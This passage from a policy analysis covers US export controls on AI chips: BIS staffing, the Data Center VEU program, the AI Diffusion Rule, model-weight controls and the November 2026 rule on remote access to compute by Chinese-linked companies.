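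AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule two months later, and BIS appears never to have issued a final version. But BIS kept its survey powers, which come from the 1950 law and the earlier executive order, so a later president could ask it to send out the same questions without going to Congress.

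### More work for the same number of licensing staff

Gregory Allen, who had defended the October 2022 controls, told Axios (2022) two months after they came out that BIS's work had "increased massively" in three to five years. GAO's figures bear this out:

| | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
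| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Positions in Export Administration | 217 | 218 (2024) | Almost none |
| Positions in Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |

The workload of the branch that handles licenses rose from about 114 applications per position to 174. Chips account for little of the increase. BIS forecast that the 2022 rule would bring in 1,700 applications a year. It did not receive that many, and even 1,700 would have been under 5% of the 2023 total. In connection with the workload, GAO mentions work on Russia, closer scrutiny of exports to China and the transfer of firearms licensing from the State Department.

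BIS got more money, but it spent most of the recent increases on other work. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, its funding roughly doubled (a 52% rise after inflation), and its funded positions grew from 403 to 585. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to the office that examines foreign communications technology. The rest of the recent growth went mainly to the controls on Russia. According to a news story reprinted by Communications Today, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told senators in 2023 that a staff of 500-plus "is obviously quite small."

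BIS's budget was $163 million in fiscal year 2022, including $22 million in emergency funds for Ukraine. By 2025 it was about $191 million, a figure implied by Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee proposed $303 million for 2026, but *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the final amount as $235 million.

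The administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, these would include 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialized engineers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns on AI policy, published a letter urging Congress to approve the increase, so such groups evidently now regard the budget of an export control office as an AI issue.

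BIS does not seem to know how many people it needs. GAO found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016 and had stopped referring to the 2016 plan after about a year. BIS said it had used a staffing model for a new assessment in March 2024, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model.

Staffing has probably worsened since. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover of nearly 20% and reviews lasting months have cut the number of licenses processed by about a quarter. A larger budget would help only slowly, because new licensing officers take time to learn rules that even specialists find confusing.

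### Should BIS oversee compute?

BIS can do several things that a new AI agency would need years to learn. It knows the chip companies, it can compel answers and its agents can investigate false ones. It is also used to handling trade secrets. And it is the only agency that could easily compare a developer's report of a cluster with records of where the chips went, at least for chips that needed a license. (Sales within the United States need none, so for American clusters it would still depend on what owners reported.)

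BIS lacks knowledge of AI models. Its engineers can determine whether a chip exceeds the performance threshold of 4,800, but that work doesn't prepare them to judge the quality of a red-team test for biological weapons. Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported their own test results to BIS, which would not have run any tests itself. BIS requested 38 engineers for 2027 to help with licenses and testify in criminal cases.

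BIS also has a different purpose from a safety regulator. Its official mission includes economic objectives and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership." Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that its job is to protect "the crown jewels of the American economy" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). That gives the agency good reason to stop a rival from getting a powerful model, but much less reason to slow down an American company building one.

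Secrecy helps BIS get honest survey answers, but it would keep outside researchers from checking them. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing survey responses unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. BIS has had trouble sharing information even inside the government. Its license system is unclassified, the system it uses to consult other departments is classified, and documents on foreign buyers are kept on a third system that few outsiders can open. Officials outside BIS told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a formal dispute, because BIS would then have to share more information with them. Defense officials also found seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on. BIS said some of the conditions were redundant or irrelevant.

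Political bargaining is a more serious problem, because a president who can trade away a chip limit could presumably do the same with a reporting duty. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100. Five weeks later, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In November 2026, NPR reported that the Commerce Department was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, 2026). Some former officials told CBS News that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling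 (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026).

NIST is the usual alternative to BIS. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute there after Biden's order and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its staff test models and study how to measure dangerous abilities, and BIS lacks that expertise. But the center cannot compel companies to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily in 2024 to let it examine new models before release. Companies may speak more openly to the center because it cannot punish them, and it would lose that advantage if it became an enforcer.

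Biden's order combined the two. NIST would write the guidance on red-team tests, and companies would be legally required to report the results to Commerce. This division of labor was sensible, although the reports were to start after 90 days and NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Moving the reports from BIS to NIST would not reduce political pressure, because both agencies answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

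Another drawback of basing compute oversight on BIS's relationships with industry is that those relationships can weaken. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found that the Commerce Department was putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with companies. BIS relied on industry advisers to write workable chip definitions in 2022, and it would probably need the same help to define training runs and clusters.

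### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. It credited the National Security Council and the Treasury with drafting the rule as well as ordering it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

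The National Security Council had also prompted the 2022 rule, so White House direction was not new, but the Treasury's part was. In GAO's account from two years earlier, Commerce drafted the chip rules and the Treasury only reviewed them. The Treasury had also just gained a role in overseeing AI models, through the classified benchmarking process it runs with the National Security Agency under Trump's 2026 order.

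BIS did not say why it named the authors. It may have been distancing itself from a rule it disliked, or the White House may have wanted it known that Commerce had lost control of the subject. In either case, the most important decisions about compute were by then being made outside the agency with the most experience of controlling it. BIS still issued the rule in its own name, and companies that need a license under it must apply to BIS.

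## How did a control on supercomputers become a licensing system for data centers?

In October 2022, BIS restricted supplies to large computing sites only if they were in China and the seller knew what the products were for. By January 2025, it had written rules that set terms for large AI data centers in most of the world. It never enforced the broadest of those rules, and the Trump administration has instead negotiated chip sales with individual governments.

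### What a seller can know

Under the EAR, a seller's knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't escape the supercomputer control by ignoring obvious signs. But a careful buyer can avoid giving such signs. About 5,130 of Nvidia's A800 chips were enough to reach the 100-petaflop limit. A Chinese operator that ordered 1,000 from each of six distributors would have exceeded it, while each distributor would have seen an order for only 19.5 petaflops, less than a fifth of the limit. An operator that later links two clusters exports nothing, so nobody has to apply for a license.

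A data center's operator knows how big the site is, who rents it and what they run. A Chinese operator had no reason to tell BIS any of this, since BIS was going to refuse the license anyway. BIS could bargain for the information only in countries where it was willing to approve the sale.

In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get licenses for some sales of A100s and H100s to additional regions, including parts of the Middle East. The October 2023 rule added 43 countries and made this a general requirement across much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Whether a sale to these countries needed a license now depended on the chip and the destination, so exporters no longer had to guess what the buyer would build. BIS meant to approve most of these sales, so the license requirement mainly let it review buyers and attach conditions.

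The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the main test. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had been removing Chinese hardware from its systems under American pressure. The companies also signed a binding security agreement that gave assurances to the American and UAE governments. Microsoft later said that licenses from the Biden administration had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE.

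### Approving the building in advance

Licensing each sale separately is a clumsy way to supply a data center, which may buy from several server makers over several years. On October 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an alternative in the Federal Register, the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) program. A validated end user is a foreign recipient that the government has approved in advance, so suppliers don't need a license for each shipment. BIS created this status in 2007, but until 2024 it was available only for sites in China and India. The new program was open to data centers in any country where AI chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5.

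An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it
- an account of any dealings with organizations on the Entity List or on US sanctions lists
- its physical security measures, and its rules on which employees could enter the site or log in
- a cybersecurity plan covering NIST standards, activity logs, staff vetting and the reporting of incidents
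- an estimate of how much compute each use of the site would require
- a description of its network and suppliers, with a plan for keeping out prohibited vendors

The applicant's government also had to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided the case. The committee must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

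BIS set conditions for each site according to the risk. Its examples included barring employees of Entity List organizations and admitting US inspectors. An operator might also have to promise not to supply compute above a set level to countries or organizations of concern. BIS was using its power over chips to limit cloud rental, which it did not yet control directly.

Approved operators had to report every January and July on the chips they held, when the chips had arrived, how they were using their compute, who their customers were, and how those customers used it. BIS could inspect the records on site. An operator could move chips only to another of its own approved locations, and needed separate permission to send them abroad.

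In return, suppliers could ship nearly everything a data center needs without individual licenses, apart from military items and goods under missile or crime controls. BIS expected only ten applications, and a company it turned down could still apply for ordinary licenses.

### National limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits on whole countries in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS explained that its earlier chip controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few dangerous places, while the new rule concerned quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, wherever they went. It argued that exporting such chips, even to a trusted company in an allied country, always carries some risk of theft or diversion. It again cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign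 subsidiaries.

BIS justified the licensing system partly on AI safety grounds, which it had not done for its earlier chip controls. It wrote that if advanced AI spread in stages, there would be time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and best models were everywhere. It also quoted a 2024 memorandum in which Biden warned that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent."

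The rule required a license to export chips above the 3A090.a limits to any country. It then treated destinations differently depending on which of three groups they were in.

Eighteen partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, were largely exempt. A company there could buy any number of chips if it certified that it would not pass them on or rent outsiders enough compute to train a model whose weights the rule controlled. The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company would not have qualified.

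China, Macau and the other D:5 countries stayed under the existing restrictions.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states. Buyers there had four routes:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer, after notifying BIS | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 |
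| Ordinary licenses | All other buyers in a country together | 790 million for 2025–2027 | About 49,900 |
| National VEU | One approved company in one country | About 5.1 billion over two years | About 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | An approved company from the United States or a partner country | A share of the company's own compute | No fixed number |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national limit converts as follows:

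790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 49,900 H100s

If a country put all of these chips in one data center and got 40% of their rated speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days. A run the size of Grok 3, four to five times as large, would take roughly eight to ten months. That is consistent with BIS's stated aim of letting these countries develop any model short of the frontier, at least for as long as the frontier kept advancing. Because the limit was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation would have covered about 22,000 of them.

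Small orders did not count toward the national limit. A government could roughly double the limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Above the limit, BIS would refuse licenses by default, and the way to get more chips was to become a validated end user.

The rule split the Data Center VEU program in two. A national authorization covered one company's sites in one country and was open to companies from anywhere outside the D:5 group and Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that a universal authorization let an American or partner-country company build around the world with a single approval. The company could put no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

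These percentages applied to a company's total compute, so BIS would have needed to know how much AI hardware Microsoft or Google had in the United States to check whether they were complying abroad. The export rule would therefore have given the government some of the same information as the reporting requirement for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110.

### The objections and the May 2025 decision

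Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Nvidia argued that controlling widely available technology would hurt American companies without making the country safer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company could expect a universal authorization, supported security standards for data centers but wanted the numerical limits removed. He said customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India would doubt they could count on American supplies and might turn to China.

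The rule also divided the European Union. Only ten of the 27 member states were among the 18 partners, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Smith's warning about China depended on Chinese companies having advanced chips to export, but in early 2025 they could not make enough for their own market. Few countries in the middle group were likely to need 50,000 H100s within three years. The limits mattered most for the Gulf states, India and Southeast Asia, where companies were planning very large sites. The diplomatic objection is harder to answer. BIS said it had chosen partners that had safeguards against diversion and companies likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. It did not explain why Ireland, which is neutral, met these criteria and Poland,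 a NATO ally, did not.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the May 15 compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and allies.

BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months without issuing the promised replacement. Because some of the text repeated older BIS guidance, companies had to work out for themselves which parts still mattered. When BIS finally removed most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also brought back a form of country sorting by adding new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

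### Bargains with one government at a time

Trump was on a tour of the Gulf when BIS announced the decision. That week the United States and the UAE agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to a condition unrelated to security, which was to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own.

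The actual approvals came more slowly and were much smaller. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to send the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. In November it let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish.

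At a TPP of at least 36,000 per chip, 35,000 Blackwell chips total at least 1.26 billion, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Each company's approval was therefore at least 1.6 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire country over three years under ordinary licenses. But it was a quarter of what G42 or Humain could have bought as a national VEU, so they might have been able to buy more under the old rule if they had met its security standards.

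In July 2026 the United States went further with the UAE, allowing its government and approved companies to get advanced chips without a license, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. The companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and the UAE operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. Ata notes in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE is the first Arab country in group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies.

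To explain the change, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its proxies, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and the more than $1 trillion the UAE had invested in the United States. These reasons had little to do with data centers. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the change as a reward for military help, and the department's explanation supports that reading.

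Qatar may be next. *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company iFynx, puts the country's quota at up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 for data centers run by American companies. These figures are tentative because the US government has not published the full terms. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the total would be six times the national limit in the AI Diffusion Rule.

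Negotiating country by country has some advantages. A government that badly wants chips will accept terms it would resent in a general rule, and officials can fit the conditions to each site. But the AI Diffusion Rule set out in advance how many chips each country in the middle group could have and what it had to do to get more. Under negotiated deals, a country's allowance also depends on its investments and its usefulness in a war, and other governments can't tell which of its concessions were for security.

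### Has anyone used the Data Center VEU program?

As far as is known, BIS has not publicly named any data center operator as a validated end user. Microsoft received individual licenses, and G42 and Humain obtained their approvals through direct negotiations. Companies had little time to use the original program, because the AI Diffusion Rule replaced its terms after three months and BIS then stopped enforcing that rule. A large buyer with access to the White House could also hope to negotiate better terms.

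The program survived the May 2025 decision, at least formally. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows that the standards BIS wrote for national and universal VEUs were still in the regulations in August 2026. They require physical, cyber and personnel security suitable for a large data center, and a credible plan for respecting human rights.

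The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes, including the split into national and universal authorizations. But the original program came from a separate rule in October 2024, so it has probably survived in its earlier form.

The administration has been hostile to the older version of the program. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in August 2025 BIS called VEU status a "loophole" and moved to withdraw it from Samsung and SK Hynix chip factories in China at the end of the year. The data center program excludes China and other countries that BIS regards as adversaries. Still, a company considering spending billions on a site that depends on VEU status would have noticed how easily BIS could take it away.

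### How much do these authorizations regulate?

The Data Center VEU program requires operators to disclose more than the basic facts that Executive Order 14110 required about large American clusters. Even if its cluster was far below the order's threshold, an approved operator in Kazakhstan would have to tell BIS twice a year who its customers were and what they used the compute for, and let American officials inspect its records. The program's measures against intruders and disloyal staff also protect the weights of any model on the site, whose security was one of the order's main concerns.

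The licensing system for data centers is already a workable design for security regulation, and the Gulf approvals suggest that foreign companies will accept strict terms to get the chips. But it is unknown how well the terms work in practice, because outsiders can't check whether operators meet conditions that the government keeps secret, and BIS has few people to check.

The authorizations do much less for safety. BIS's published examples of conditions concern who gets access to the compute, and none requires an operator or its customers to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Kazakh operator could rent its whole site to an American developer that skipped every safety test without breaking any of these conditions. The authorizations also do not apply to data centers in the United States, where companies train most frontier models.

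The conditions that the 2024 rule places on an approved data center's chips are also fragile, because they end once those chips no longer need an export license for that location. BIS can therefore end its own oversight of a site by relaxing export controls on the country, even for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the country's help in a war.

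## How did the rules come to cover rented computing power and AI model weights?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could generally rent one in Malaysia, because US chip controls applied to shipments and renting a chip does not involve shipping it. BIS first proposed to find out who was renting, then briefly put finished models under export control, and finally required licenses for chips going to data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

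### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud service is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this advice in 2014. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

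On this view, the customer gets the result of a calculation but not the computer. The distinction makes sense when a company rents servers to test a bridge design, but it works badly for AI, because the result is a trained model that the customer can download and keep.

It was less clear whether BIS could change its position without Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item, and an hour of computing is hard to describe as an item. But the act also lets BIS restrict how people use exported goods, and renting out a data center's chips could count as a use. To remove the doubt, some members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have added remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may control. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026.

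Meanwhile, renting out computing power had become a large business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. Even the low end of that range would provide more than three times the processing performance of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese customers once had on order.

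### Asking cloud providers about their customers

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public whether it should regulate cloud providers whose customers train large models. It took comments on its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) until December 18. By then, Biden had already told the Commerce Department to act.

Executive Order 14110 dealt with foreign renters separately from American developers. It told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that fast requires about 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision, so hardly any customer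 would have qualified.

BIS published its proposal on January 29, 2024. It combined the reports on AI training with a know-your-customer requirement, like the checks banks make before opening an account. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had 15 days to report a training run that met the definition. BIS based the identity checks on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers.

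The proposal would have done more to inform the government about rentals than to prevent them. It covered American providers and their resellers, so it apparently would not have applied to a foreign company that ran its own data centers, as Megaspeed did. BIS still had not issued a final version a year later, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order.

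BIS revived the idea of customer checks in January 2026 as a condition on chip sales. Its rule on H200 exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) required buyers to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS could demand this because the buyer wanted a license, whereas the 2024 proposal would have imposed checks on American providers who were not seeking one.

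### Model weights as an export

BIS could also control the model weights that customers trained on rented computing power, instead of the rental itself. It did this in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced AI models. The entry, classified as technology, covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

This was the reporting threshold from Biden's order, but under the export rules, a developer that crossed it needed permission to send its own model abroad. BIS exempted most transfers to companies headquartered in the United States and its 18 partner countries, and would have reviewed others with a presumption of denial.

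BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights that developers produced abroad using controlled chips. If a Chinese company had rented H100s in Malaysia for a training run above the threshold, it would apparently have needed an American license to send the weights to Shanghai. BIS could have regulated some uses of rented computing power this way without calling the rental an export, but only for models trained above the threshold, and only if it learned of the transfer. Customs inspections would be little help in detecting one, because a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits fits on a few ordinary hard drives or can be sent over the internet.

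BIS did not control weights that their developer had published. The EAR generally do not cover published information, and a license requirement for a file that anyone can download would achieve little. BIS also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one. This exemption kept the entry from restricting American companies' products when foreign buyers could get a model as good for free. It also meant that a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

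Entry 4E091 never had any practical effect because BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. American developers can now send unpublished weights abroad without this kind of license, although the older restrictions on particular buyers and military uses still apply. PolicyRisk mentions limits on weight transfers among the conditions for H200 sales, so some control over weights survives in individual licenses.

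### The 2026 dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued guidance on training models for Chinese companies. The guidance warned that a seller might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew both that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller will rarely know that a model is meant for such uses. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

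The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also caused a problem with chip sales. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved some of these requirements to another part of the regulations. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that compliance staff at distributors began to ask whether BIS had suspended those older requirements along with the rule.

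On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on buying the best chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such sales. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023. Bloomberg then reported that officials had spent the week arguing over whether the administration had accidentally created the loophole, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked buyers in Malaysia and Singapore.

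BIS has the better legal argument, since declining to enforce a rule does not repeal the requirements that came before it. If BIS is right, anyone who sold to these subsidiaries without a license broke the law and could face penalties for sales as far back as 2023. But the companies' confusion was understandable, because BIS had left a rule it was not enforcing in the regulations for a year without saying which parts still applied. When it removed the text in November, Morrison Foerster described the change as restoring earlier license requirements for dozens of countries.

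Restricting purchases by subsidiaries also left renting as the obvious alternative. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy 5,000 H100s, but it could rent the same number from a Singaporean company. By late August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that US controls might expand to cover remote use.

### The November 2026 rule

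The remote-access rule took effect on November 19. It refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" and "SI models" because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote, Executive Order 14434 replaces "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI." The "SI semiconductors" are the same kinds of chip that 3A090 already covered.

The rule adds an end-use control, like the 2022 one for supercomputers. A company needs a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Legally, the license is still for the chip, so BIS did not have to declare that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley therefore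 reads the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the 2009 position.

Compute is significant above 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the chips' individual scores:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark used to estimate the cost of a large training run, renting this many chips for a year would cost about $13 million. The limit is low compared with those in earlier rules. It equals about 2,400 A100s, less than half the number that counted as a supercomputer under the 2022 rules. At 16-bit precision, it comes to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 1/133 of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

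A cluster of 760 H100s is also far smaller than a frontier developer needs. At 40% utilization, it would take about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4 and more than ten to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a cluster of this size can serve many users, and BIS says it wants to restrict compute for "training or running" advanced models. Earlier chip rules, which focused on the processing power needed for training, had allowed exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running models.

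Because TPP is a rate, the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without triggering the license requirement, while renting 2,000 for one day would exceed the limit, even though the first rental provides 128 times as much computing.

BIS anticipated two ways around the limit. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. (Biden's order had counted each data center separately.) An operator also cannot avoid it by waiting until the chips have arrived to sign up Chinese customers. The new control applies to transfers, and the EAR treat a change in how someone uses a controlled item within a foreign country as a kind of transfer.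 Suppose a Malaysian company with 5,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese firm, which later asks for 300 more. The total of 900 is over the limit, so the operator needs a license before it agrees, even though no chip has moved.

The rule also sets aside the usual *de minimis* allowance, under which the EAR does not cover foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. An American-origin chip covered by the rule remains controlled after a foreign company builds it into a server.

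A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That might work for running models, since the work can be spread over many sites, but it is a poor way to train them. Supplying the million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress estimate would also take more than 1,300 such rentals.

Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the limit must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." The wording suggests that BIS was less sure of its power over arrangements that predate the rule. The threat to future chip orders is probably enough to make operators comply, since an AI data center that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind.

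Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives TikTok's local operations as an example of who might benefit. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train language models, and a cloud provider does not normally see what its customers run. For the first time, whether a company needs a license for an AI chip may depend on the type of model someone else runs on it.

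### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

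Garekar describes the result as a two-tier system in Singapore, where local operators need licenses and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. The exemption applies to the five-country requirement but not to the remote-access control, so Amazon would still need a license to supply its Singapore data center if it knew that the site would rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba. But a Singaporean cloud company now needs a license from Washington even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor in the same position does not.

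Singapore's government responded cautiously, saying it was studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. The government has reason to be careful, because BIS wrote that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

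A third part of the rule concerns chip production. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country where AI chips need a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have TSMC make a substitute for the hardware it can no longer rent.

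### Objections and open questions

The rule has strong support in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The Commerce Department may have been less keen. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, an official Buchanan named as part of the White House group that believed in compute, said Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Commerce of obstructing it for months.

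BIS may not have prepared the rule carefully. It issued the rule as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, portrays the department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. As in 2022, BIS put the rule into force before taking comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. Remote access was not a sudden emergency, since BIS had asked the public about it three years earlier.

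Comments are due by January 19, 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing operators. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up compute. BIS refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity." The difference matters to an operator with ten Chinese customers who rent 100 H100s each, because the customers exceed the limit together but not individually. It is also unclear how the 90-day deadline fits with the exemption for recommender systems.

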